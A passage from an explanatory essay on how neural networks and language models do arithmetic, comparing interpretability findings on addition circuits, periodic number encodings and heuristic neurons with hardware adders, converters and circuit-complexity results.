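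Much smaller networks learned the task. The smallest had three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons, with 422 parameters in total, and some training runs still produced perfect solutions. Primozic checked accuracy on 32,385 pairs, which the post describes as all the possible inputs. (There are 32,896 pairs even if the order doesn't matter, so the check apparently missed a few.)

A network with only three layers could still use logic gates. Lookahead adders also avoid passing carries along one column at a time, and the threshold circuits of Cotofana and Vassiliadis add signed-digit numbers of any length in two layers. The weights are better evidence against this. In the first layer, they roughly double from each binary place to the next, and matching bits of the two numbers mostly have similar weights. For example, one neuron's weights for the six lowest bits of the first number are −0.027, −0.055,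 −0.106, −0.25, −0.470 and −1. Its weights for the two highest bits are 0.

Primozic had repeatedly rounded weights that were already close to values such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which made the pattern easier to see and may have strengthened it. But the rounding can't explain the doubling from −0.027 to −0.055 and −0.106, because none of these is a round value.

A neuron with these weights multiplies each bit by its place value and adds the results. Apart from a constant, its input is therefore proportional to the sum of the two numbers, or here, the sum of their last six bits. The neuron gets this total without computing any digit or carry.

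The network still has to turn the total back into bits. The first layer's nonlinear function produces outputs that rise and fall in waves as the total increases. Three of the neurons that Primozic plotted had periods of 4, 8 and 32. When we count upwards in binary, the units digit repeats every 2 numbers, the twos digit every 4 and the fours digit every 8, so a wave with the right period can supply a digit of the answer directly. The later layers mostly combine these waves and flatten their tops and bottoms, which pushes each output towards 1 or −1.

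### A 3-bit example

A 3-bit example shows how this avoids carries. In binary, 3 + 4 is 011 + 100. Weighting the bits by 4, 2 and 1 and adding them gives (2 + 1) + 4 = 7. Similarly, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101, which gives (2 + 1) + (4 + 1) = 8.

For a total s and a digit that repeats with period T, an idealized neuron could compute

−sin(2π(s + ½)/T)

This is negative in the first half of each period, where the digit is 0, and positive in the second half, where the digit is 1.

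| Digit of the sum | Period | Wave at 7 | Wave at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 8 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| Twos | 4 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Units | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The signs give 111 for the first sum and 000 for the second. The second result is correct because 8 is 1000 in binary and the network drops the leading 1. In a ripple-carry adder, the second sum would start a carry in the units column that passes through the other two columns. In the network, every wave instead moves one step and crosses zero.

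The drawback is that the network needs more precision. The fours wave is only 0.38 from zero on either side of the point where the digit changes. In an 8-bit version, the wave for the highest digit would be 0.012 from zero at totals of 127 and 128, so a small error in the weights could give the wrong digit.

### How much the activation function contributed

The first layer's activation function, the nonlinear function applied in each neuron, was one Primozic had designed for binary logic and named Ameo. It looks like one period of a flattened sine wave. Standard activation functions such as tanh, which the other two layers used, only rise as their input increases, so a single neuron with such a function can't output a high value when exactly one of two bits is 1 and a low value otherwise. A single neuron with Ameo can, because its output can rise and then fall.

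This operation, called XOR, gives the units digit when we add two bits. Recovering any other binary digit from a total requires the same kind of rise and fall. The choice of activation function therefore supplied an important part of the solution before training began. If the network used only tanh, the units digit would be especially hard to recover, because it changes each time the total increases by one, from 0 to 510.

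Primozic also replaced Ameo with a sine function and got much the same solution, except that the weights were fractions of π instead of 1. So the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of Ameo. But a sine is also a wave, so a network with tanh in the first layer would be a better test of whether training finds this method without help.

In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) found some evidence of a similar approach in a network without a custom activation function. They trained a transformer with about 700,000 parameters to add 7-bit binary numbers, one token per bit, starting with the units. After training on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs, it added almost all the others correctly. They considered whether the model added column by column with carries, as a computer's processor does, or converted each number to an internal value, calculated with those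 values and converted the result back to bits.

They favour the second hypothesis. Their evidence is correlations among the model's internal representations and a test that removes information about the numbers' values, which they consider crucial to the output. They also point out that small language models can learn sines and square roots, for which symbolic procedures are complicated. This argument is weaker, because a network could use different methods for different operations. In a control experiment with random answers, the model needed 1,000 passes through the training data to memorize 87.8 per cent of them, compared with fewer than 50 passes to learn addition. This is good evidence against memorization, but it doesn't help decide between carries and values.

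### Converters

Outside digital adders, engineers have long used both halves of the 8-bit network's method. A digital-to-analog converter turns bits into a voltage or current, for example to drive a loudspeaker. In a simple type, each bit switches on a current through its own resistor, which is sized to make the current twice that of the next lower bit. The currents add up in a shared wire. Primozic noticed the network's resemblance to such a converter after puzzling over the weights. The main difference is that the network feeds two numbers into the same converter, so it adds them as it converts them.

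The second half resembles the part of a folding converter whose output rises and falls repeatedly as the input voltage increases. Comparing this output with a threshold gives one binary digit, and circuits that fold more often give lower-order digits. In practice the folds are rounded, like sine waves, so designers rely mainly on the points where the output crosses the threshold. The signs in the 3-bit example work the same way.

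An engineer who knew about both converters could have designed this adder, but would have had little reason to, because an ordinary digital adder doesn't need such precise components. Mechanical devices can also add without digits. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a slide rule with evenly spaced marks. To add 3 and 4, we slide one ruler until its zero is next to the 3 on the other, then read the number next to its 4, which is 7.

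### Neurons that detect simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor by memorizing examples. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The operands ranged from 0 to 300, and every answer was a single token.

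Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the later layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, six heads were enough for addition, but multiplication took 20. The researchers then patched individual neurons and ranked them by effect. The model still answered correctly when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or roughly 1.5 per cent, and set the rest to their average values.

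The researchers plotted the activity of each of these neurons against both input numbers. One neuron is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular remainder, to a pattern such as a 6 in the tens place, or to two equal numbers. For division, some neurons favour a small set of apparently unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7.

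Together, such neurons can identify a single answer. Each one slightly raises the scores of some answers without ruling out the rest, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest total. For 226 − 68, the neuron for 150 to 180 raises the scores of 31 candidates. A neuron for results that end in 8 would raise the scores of only three of these: 158, 168 and 178. Of those three, a neuron for results from 130 to 160 would raise only the score of 158.

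Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation in Llama 3 8B to at least one type of heuristic. To test whether a neuron detects even results, for instance, the procedure counts the questions with even results, takes that number of questions on which the neuron is most active, and checks whether at least 60 per cent of those have even results. For neurons that favour particular answers, it also considers how much they raise the correct answer's score.

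### Removing the heuristics

The researchers then tested the neurons by ablation, first setting all the neurons for one pattern to zero and comparing questions that fit the pattern with questions that didn't. Accuracy on the matching questions fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, a larger drop than on the others. Nikankin and colleagues explain that accuracy didn't fall further because neurons for other patterns also support the right answer, and because some neurons aren't active on every question that fits their pattern.

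In the second test, they removed neurons for several patterns at once, choosing the patterns separately for each question. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for patterns that didn't fit the question. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers repeated this on saved versions of the model from 23,000 training steps, when it first did arithmetic well, to 143,000 steps, and got similar results throughout. They found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

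These tests are good evidence that the neurons matter and that their labels partly indicate when. But they don't show that the neurons are unrelated to one another. In the second test, the researchers used the correct answer to help choose which neurons to remove, so they tended to remove the ones that favour it. Removing those neurons would damage a well-organized algorithm just as much as a loose collection of rules.

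A loose collection of rules doesn't explain the model's mistakes well either. If the model had learned its rules piecemeal, we would expect it to fail on questions that match too few of them. Nikankin and colleagues tested this idea on 50 questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. On average, the questions it got wrong matched more of the neurons, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

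### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B but concluded that both add with a single algorithm, the Clock, so the disagreement can't be due to a difference between models. It may be partly a matter of description, because a neuron in a periodic code can look like a simple rule when we examine it alone.

Suppose a neuron's activity follows a smooth wave with period 100 and peaks when the sum ends in 62. The ten endings with the highest activity are 58 to 66 and either 57 or 67, so at least seven of them are in the sixties. If all endings are equally common, the labelling procedure would classify this neuron as a detector for sums with a 6 in the tens place, and the label would not show that the activity follows a wave.

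Some of the paper's examples from Llama 3 8B fit this interpretation. The ten numbers that one neuron favours most include 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963, which all leave a remainder of 63 modulo 100. Its labels are a 6 in the tens place and an ending of 64. Another neuron responds when either input leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 5. These neurons would fit among the 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that Feucht and colleagues grouped by period.

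There is a similar hint in the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned version of that model. They list three neurons from layers 19 and 20, and each scores between 0.87 and 0.92 for two neighbouring digits: 0 and 1, 6 and 7, or 8 and 9. Unlike a rule for a single digit, a wave with period 10 would explain this, because its value changes gradually from one digit to the next. Some neurons in later layers are more selective. One in layer 28 scores 0.998 for sums that end in 2 and isn't listed for any other digit. The model may therefore start with broad waves and sharpen them later, as the small binary adder does.

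The labels also depend on how a problem is written. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same types to neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for problems written in symbols, as Python code and in words. For addition, 54 per cent of these shared neurons were assigned exactly the same types in all three formats, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for each of the other operations. The types overlapped far more than they would by chance, and some of the differences probably come from neurons near the 60 per cent threshold. Still, the types agreed less than we would expect if each neuron applied one fixed rule.

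Naganna and colleagues also took cases where the model answered correctly in one format but failed on the same two numbers in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the first format into the second. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. But these neurons help output the answer, so copying their activity could transfer the right answer whatever method the model had used to compute it.

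A label can also be correct without explaining the calculation. To detect results between 150 and 180, a neuron must combine both inputs, since neither 226 nor 68 alone shows that their difference is in that range. The neuron could use an analog calculation, giving the first number a positive weight and the second a negative one, and responding when the total falls within the range. It could also combine waves, and the label "result range" would still be correct.

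The periodic account is less complete for operations other than addition. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with a general-purpose fit that uses the same number of dimensions but does not assume any periods. On addition, the general fit raised the correct answer's score by 6.13, less than the helix did. On multiplication by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the general fit raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse on division by 5 and on a simple equation, and the researchers acknowledge that these tasks may use additional structure.

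One subtraction neuron described by Nikankin and colleagues also doesn't fit the decimal periods. The procedure labelled it as detecting multiples of 8. The ten numbers it favours most, including 96, 192, 384 and 768, are all multiples of 16. Llama's decimal circles can't distinguish 8 from 108, although only 8 is a multiple of 8. A model may well have a periodic method for addition and more specialized rules for other operations.

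The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the heuristics with a "robust" algorithm that would work on every question. Maltoni and Ferrara hesitate to use the word even for the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, because it approximates the trigonometric formulas numerically and can't switch to another modulus. But a hardware adder is also limited to a fixed width, and a slightly inaccurate calculation can still follow a definite procedure.

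For addition in Llama, the periodic account explains more than the bag of heuristics. The bag of heuristics predicts that many neurons will each favour some set of answers, but doesn't specify which sets. The periodic account predicts groups of neurons with a few decimal periods and, within each group, enough different peaks to cover all the remainders. McCracken and colleagues similarly argue that in modular addition, neurons that look different can belong to the same abstract algorithm. The two accounts of Llama's addition are therefore largely compatible descriptions of the same neurons. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that no algorithm connects these neurons. The question is still open for multiplication and division.

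### Addition by table

Computers have also added by looking up stored answers. The first version of the IBM 1620, a decimal computer announced in 1959, had no ordinary adding circuit. It used each pair of digits to form an address in memory, where a table held the last digit of their sum and marked any carry. To add 36 and 59, it looked up 6 and 9 and found 5 with a carry. It then looked up 3 and 5 and included the carry to get 9, for a total of 95.

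The feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles an entry in this table. The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe are less similar, because many of them contribute to each answer and none determines a digit by itself. Erasing the 1620's entry for 6 and 9 would spoil every sum that used it, but removing all the neurons for one pattern still left the language model with the right answer on about two thirds of the matching questions.

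If converters, slide rules and lookup tables all count as precedents, an engineer can find one for almost any way of adding, so finding a match after the network is trained proves little. Primozic based his guess before training on digital adders, and it was wrong.

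## Why hardware and trained networks agree or differ

A hardware design is more likely to predict what a network learns if the conditions that led engineers to choose it also apply during training. Methods with few sequential steps suit both chips and networks, but most other conditions differ.

| | Arithmetic chip | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential steps | Every gate on the slowest path adds delay | The number of layers limits the steps per token |
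| Inputs to each unit | Usually a few | Hundreds or thousands |
| Signals | Gates restore each signal to 0 or 1 | Values are continuous, and small errors can build up |
| Rare mistakes | One wrong case is a fault | Rare cases add little to the training loss |
| Origin of the method | Engineers plan it | Training adjusts the weights in small steps |
| Number format | Engineers choose it | It depends on the text, the tokens and the task |

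The Pentium's five harmful table entries affected very few divisions but cost Intel $475 million. A network that fails on an equally rare kind of problem has almost the same training loss as a perfect one, so training does little to correct it. Quirke and colleagues had to add more sums with long carry chains to their training data.

### Few steps, many inputs

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which is a good reason to expect it to use something like carry lookahead instead of ripple carry. The accurate two-layer addition models do move carries across several columns per layer.

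The comparison with a chip is inexact, though, because an attention head can draw on every earlier position and a neuron can add up hundreds of values. Theorists have defined classes of circuits that are closer to networks because their gates can take any number of inputs. One such class, AC0, contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Addition is in AC0 because the expanded lookahead formula for each carry needs only a layer of ANDs followed by an OR.

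The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. A majority gate resembles a neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Unlike AC0 circuits, TC0 circuits can multiply two long numbers.

### Dividing with remainders

*Log Depth Circuits for Division and Related Problems* (Beame, Cook and Hoover, 1986) starts from the practical observation that computers divide much more slowly than they add, subtract or multiply. Circuits with two inputs per gate could add, subtract or multiply n-bit numbers in depth proportional to log n, but division had long seemed to need depth proportional to (log n)². Newton's method gives this figure because it takes about log₂ n successive rounds, each of which includes a multiplication of depth proportional to log n.

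Beame and colleagues used a series instead of rounds. To find 1/y, they take the first power of two above y, written 2^j, and set u = 1 − y/2^j, which is at most 1/2. Then

1/y = (1 + u + u² + u³ + …)/2^j

For y = 7, the power of two is 8 and u is 1/8. Four terms of the series give 0.14282, and the true value is 0.142857. Newton's method reaches the same value as the four terms in two rounds if it starts from 1/8, but its second round needs the result of the first. The terms of the series don't depend on one another, so a circuit can compute them all at once if it has a fast way to multiply many numbers.

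A circuit can use remainders to multiply numbers by adding exponents. Take 4 × 6 × 3 with the moduli 7 and 13. Modulo 7, the factors 4, 6 and 3 equal 3⁴, 3³ and 3¹, so the product is 3⁸. Since 3⁶ leaves remainder 1, 3⁸ leaves the same remainder as 3², which is 2. Modulo 13, the factors equal 2², 2⁵ and 2⁴, so the product is 2¹¹, which leaves 7. For each modulus, the circuit looks up the exponents in a small table, adds them and looks up the result. To handle long numbers, it uses many small primes as moduli.

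The pair (2, 7) then has to be converted back to an ordinary number. With the constants 78 and 14 from the earlier example, we get 2 × 78 + 7 × 14 = 254, and the answer is 254 minus some multiple of 91. Allender explains in *The Division Breakthroughs* that there are few possible multiples, so a circuit can try subtracting all of them at once and keep the correct result, which here is 254 − 182 = 72.

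Majority gates can add many numbers in a fixed number of layers, which puts the whole method in TC0. However, the 1986 circuits contain built-in constants, such as the product of all the primes, and computing these took more work than theorists wanted to allow for constructing a circuit. In 2001 Bill Hesse proved that division is in TC0 even under the strictest of the usual limits on that work.

The proof also requires comparing two numbers in remainder form, which is awkward on a chip. Allender does this by computing each number as a fraction of the whole range, which is 91 here. Since 78/91 = 6/7 and 14/91 = 2/13, the code (1, 10) for 36 gives 1 × 6/7 + 10 × 2/13 = 2.396. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.396, which is 36/91. The code (5, 8) for 47 gives 5.516, which leaves 0.516, so 47 is larger. For long numbers, the fractions need many digits. This precision adds area and delay on a chip,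 but the proof allows any circuit whose size grows only as a power of the input length. A shallow circuit for remainder division can therefore still be unattractive to build.

### Transformers and the same class of circuits

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that TC0 circuits can compute whatever a standard transformer can compute in one pass, even if the number of bits per value grows as a power of the input length n. Earlier proofs for standard attention, surveyed in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), allowed only about log n bits. Chiang's proof depends on Hesse's result because transformers use exponentials and division to compute attention weights. The circuit that imitates the transformer therefore uses the remainders, but the transformer itself need not.

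This result sets an upper limit on what transformers can do but doesn't show that they can divide. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove the converse in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* for a slightly idealized transformer that receives extra blank tokens after the question as working space. If the number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of the input length, such transformers can solve every problem in TC0, including dividing long numbers.

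*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that numerical precision matters more than most other design choices. With a fixed number of bits per value, padded transformers of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in AC0. If the number of bits grows logarithmically with input length, they can solve exactly those in TC0. Making the model wider does not close this gap. In this setting, a padded transformer with fixed precision could add numbers of any length but not multiply them.

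These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, Bai and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer could multiply four-digit numbers but didn't learn to do so from questions and answers alone. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If a method works only when several parts are in place, the first part alone may not reduce the loss, so gradient descent may not develop it.

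The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, and for two-digit sums even a table of all 10,000 answers is a shallow circuit. Membership in TC0 also doesn't determine which algorithm is used to solve a problem. For example, a TC0 circuit can multiply two numbers without remainders, by forming the usual rows and adding them. The shallow circuits described here need remainders only for division and for products of many numbers. Language models have circular codes even when they add two numbers, so circuit complexity can't explain those codes.

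### The preference for wide margins

A network's margin is the difference between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. A wide margin protects the answer against small errors in the network's continuous values. Training also favours wide margins, because the usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even after every answer is correct. Scaling up all the weights would widen the margin without improving the method, so developers often add a penalty for large weights. Training then favours methods that produce the widest margin from weights of limited size.

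Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which weights achieve the widest margin for addition modulo a prime p. They studied a network with one hidden layer in which each neuron has a weight u for every value of a, a weight v for every value of b and a weight w for every answer c. The score of c is the sum over all neurons of

(u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

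Nothing in this formula requires the weights to form waves. But Morwani and colleagues proved that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every solution with the widest margin has this form for each neuron in use:

u(a) = λ cos(α + 2πfa/p)

v(b) = λ cos(β + 2πfb/p)

w(c) = λ cos(α + β + 2πfc/p)

Each neuron has a single frequency f, while λ sets its strength and α and β set where its waves start. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 occurs in at least one neuron.

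Squaring u(a) + v(b) gives the term 2u(a)v(b), and a product of two cosines contains the cosine of the sum of their angles. That sum depends on a + b, as the task requires. The square also produces unwanted terms, which cancel when the network combines neurons whose waves start at different points.

The proof also explains why a neuron doesn't mix frequencies. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum with one term for each frequency, and each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. The weight penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.707 of what it would be with a single frequency. Each product is then 0.354 as large, and the two products add up to 0.707. A neuron that uses a single frequency therefore contributes about 41 per cent more to the margin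 under the same limit.

The widest possible margin, for weights of a standard total size, is

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

For large p, doubling the modulus reduces this by a factor of about 2.8, so larger moduli leave less room for error.

Other weights also give the right answer for every pair. The paper constructs an example with no preference for particular frequencies, but that example has a narrower margin. In experiments with modulus 71, gradient descent with the matching weight penalty came close to the theoretical margin, and almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency. With a more common activation function and penalty, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 per cent of a neuron's wave power.

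The theorem covers one hidden layer, a squared activation and an unusual measure of weight size, so it applies only loosely to transformers. Under the theorem, a network must use every frequency, but the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used only a few. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log n can give a reasonable margin, which may be why deeper networks use far fewer than all of them. The theorem also assumes a prime modulus, so it doesn't predict whether a network trained on a composite modulus will tend to use frequencies that divide it.

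*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of k numbers. Its proof requires four times as many neurons for each additional number, reaching 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47. Both theorems describe the best solution, not how training reaches it. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies the training process in a similar network. In its account, training repeatedly stalls until the network learns one more Fourier feature.

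In these arguments, Fourier features follow from the symmetry of modular addition and the penalty on large weights. Delay, carries and separate channels play no part, so a network can resemble a residue number system even though none of the engineers' reasons for using one applies. The resemblance should also fail where those reasons mattered most. Engineers want coprime moduli because each channel then adds information, but a network can widen its margin by using a frequency that repeats information it already has.

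### Spikes without arithmetic

Language models also get structure from the text they learn from. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 vary at each period. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained system they examined. These included transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a vector based on the words it occurs with.

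The same spikes appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, even though a list can't perform addition. The list's spikes probably exist because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 51 or 203.

To find out whether the spikes mean that an embedding contains the remainder in a usable form, the researchers trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read each number's remainder from its embedding and scored them by Cohen's kappa:

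κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the modulus, and 1/T is the accuracy of guessing. As a percentage, κ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. At modulus 10, the probe scored 85 on the transformer, so it read the last digit correctly about 87 per cent of the time. It scored 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design. On the LSTM it was at chance, even though the LSTM's period-10 spike was stronger than the transformer's.

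### Why a spike is not enough

The paper's main theorem explains how this can happen. For each remainder, we take the average embedding of all the numbers in that coset. Let Φ be the total power of the waves that repeat every T numbers, including shorter waves that fit a whole number of times into T. For N numbers,

Φ/N = average squared distance of the coset averages from the overall average

A spike therefore measures how far apart the coset averages are. It doesn't depend on how widely the numbers within each coset are scattered.

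If Φ is zero, all the coset averages are equal, and logistic regression, the linear probe the researchers used, can't distinguish the cosets. The paper states this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have values 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, but the linear rule "negative means even" classifies four of the six correctly.

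The more important half of the theorem is that Φ can be as large as we like while a linear classifier does barely better than guessing. The proof gives each number a single value. For T = 10, this is

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

When A is 5 and B is 0.03, the number 347 has the value 5 × 7 + 0.03 × 34 = 36.02, and every number below 1,000 that ends in 7 lies between 35 and 38. The ten last digits form separate groups, which a linear classifier can tell apart. If B is 60 instead, the numbers from 0 to 9 have values from 0 to 45, those from 10 to 19 have values from 60 to 105, and the last digits keep cycling from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten intervals, so it classifies at most 10.9 per cent of the 1,000 numbers correctly. But Φ is the same in both cases, because changing B moves all the coset averages by the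 same amount.

What matters for the probe is a ratio:

separation = spread between coset averages / spread within cosets

The researchers measured both along the direction in the embeddings that maximizes their ratio. At modulus 10, the LSTM's ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which give the LSTM a running sum like a transformer's residual stream, raised its score at modulus 10 from chance to 39.

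### Changing the text

To find out where the readable remainders came from, the researchers also trained the transformer on altered text or limited how much text it could use at once.

| Change | κ at modulus 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| The model sees only 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| The model sees only 2 tokens at a time | 40.6 |
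| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 28.8 |
| Each number is a random draw with the usual overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes were nearly identical in all these models. Even random draws preserve them, because they depend only on how often each number occurs. The probe scores depend on context. They fall when numbers cannot interact, even though the model can still learn from the words around each one. They also fall when the numbers come from other documents, which keeps the order of the numbers but removes their connection to the surrounding words. The model must therefore use both the surrounding words and the interaction between numbers.

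A readable remainder may also help with arithmetic. When the researchers later trained two of these models on six- and nine-digit addition, the one that had learned from unaltered text improved much faster than the one that had learned from random draws. But the second model had never seen numbers used sensibly, so it may have lacked more than readable remainders. The patching and ablation experiments on GPT-J and Llama are better evidence that models calculate with their circular codes.

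The optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change of weights, affects the result too. The transformer scored 85.4 with the Muon optimizer and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent model, did slightly better with AdamW (80.1 against 76.7). An engineer's reasons for choosing a number format would not predict such differences.

### How tokens and bases create remainders

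A model can also learn these periods without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with numbers of up to nine digits split into tokens of up to three digits. Probes recovered the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, whichever optimizer was used. To add 2,600 and 1,700, such a model must output 300 as the last token, which is 600 + 700 modulo 1,000. Splitting the numbers into tokens therefore turns ordinary addition into modular addition, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000.

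When every number and answer fitted into one token, this pressure disappeared. The periods then varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. The researchers confirmed the effect on six-digit sums, where three-digit tokens produced the decimal periods but six-digit tokens did not. This may also be why Zhou and colleagues found no short-period waves in a model trained only on small sums.

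The number base also affects what a network learns. Probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 from models trained on six-digit addition in base 10, and remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from those trained in base 15. In base 16, the probes failed and the waves had arbitrary periods. The researchers explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. 10 and 15 are each the product of two coprime numbers greater than 1, but 16 is not, so addition modulo 16 doesn't split into smaller independent additions.

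This explanation is attractive and is the paper's closest link to residue hardware, but three bases are too few to establish it. The transformers that predicted pseudo-random numbers did separate remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8, even though those moduli aren't coprime either. If the explanation is right, base 9 should fail like base 16, and base 14 should give readable remainders modulo 2, 7 and 14.

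The scores of the model trained on ordinary text are also evidence against a clean split into separate channels for 2 and 5. Its probe scored 96.1 at modulus 2 and 85.4 at modulus 10, but only 63.5 at modulus 5. If the channels were separate, a probe would have to combine them to find the last digit, so modulus 5 should be at least as easy as modulus 10. The embeddings seem to encode the last digit more directly than its remainder modulo 5.

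### Decimal text as a common source

A likeness between a language model and arithmetic hardware can therefore come from decimal notation. People write numbers in base 10, and a model trained on their texts picks up decimal patterns whether or not it can add. Decimal computers such as the IBM 1620 also got base 10 from the people who used them. When such a machine and a language model both treat the last digit separately, they may share only this human source. The paper's title refers to traits that evolve separately under similar pressures, but period 10 is often more like a trait inherited from a common ancestor.

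The periods support this reading. The moduli in Abdelhamid and Koppula's residue circuits, such as 127 and 129, were each one away from a power of two, which suits binary hardware. The periods that researchers find in language models are mostly divisors of powers of ten. Guesses based on residue chips would have been wrong, but the periods could have been guessed from how people write numbers, without any knowledge of computer engineering.

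Decimal notation doesn't account for every remainder. In smaller models, probes for remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 are mostly at chance, as we would expect if only decimal patterns mattered. But the probe for modulus 3 scored 99.8 in Llama 3 8B, and in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the probes scored 98.8 for modulus 3, 84.4 for modulus 7 and 92.0 for modulus 9. Remainders modulo 3 and 9 are related to decimal digits, since a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder, but modulus 7 has no such simple rule. DeepSeek-V3 may have learned remainders modulo 7 from calendars, multiplication tables or worked problems in its training text, or because they are useful in calculation, but the probes can't distinguish these explanations.

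## Confirmation bias and how to test a borrowed hypothesis

Someone who expects a language model to use a residue number system will look for remainders and will probably find some. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for one's own beliefs. *Convergent Evolution* found spikes at period 10 in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, so finding the same spikes in a model does not by itself confirm that it uses a residue number system.

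If a prediction fails, a researcher can widen it until it fits. McCracken and colleagues widened the prediction from cosets to approximate cosets when networks for modular addition often didn't use exact ones. The wider term includes exact cosets, so they also say their theory agrees with another team's finding of exact cosets in networks trained on permutations. Because either kind of coset can count as support, the theory is hard to refute.

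Failed guesses are also easy to forget. Quirke and colleagues reported the two hypotheses about carries they had rejected before arriving at the three carry states. If they had reported only the final hypothesis, it would have looked like a successful first guess.

### Two accounts of the same networks

Networks trained on permutations are a good case study because two teams examined the same kind of network on the same task and found different mathematics in it. Both teams were working with familiar theory, though neither was looking for a hardware design.

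A permutation of five objects is a rule that sends each number from 1 to 5 to a number from 1 to 5, with no two sent to the same number. There are 120 permutations. Given two of them, a and b, the network has to output the permutation ab, which is equivalent to applying b and then a. The order matters. If a swaps 1 and 2, and b swaps 2 and 3, then applying b first sends 1 to 2, but applying a first sends 1 to 3.

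In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve this task with representation theory, which represents permutations as matrices. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The network would convert a and b to matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with each candidate answer c by computing a trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is greatest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

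The evidence came from a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input weights lay almost entirely within 17 of 120 possible dimensions. Those 17 belong to two representations. The sign representation records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together, they explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix of ab, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from guessing.

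Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Permutations have cosets too, such as the set of 24 permutations that send 1 to 5. The researchers noticed that a neuron's input from a or from b took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup (a set of permutations closed under composition).

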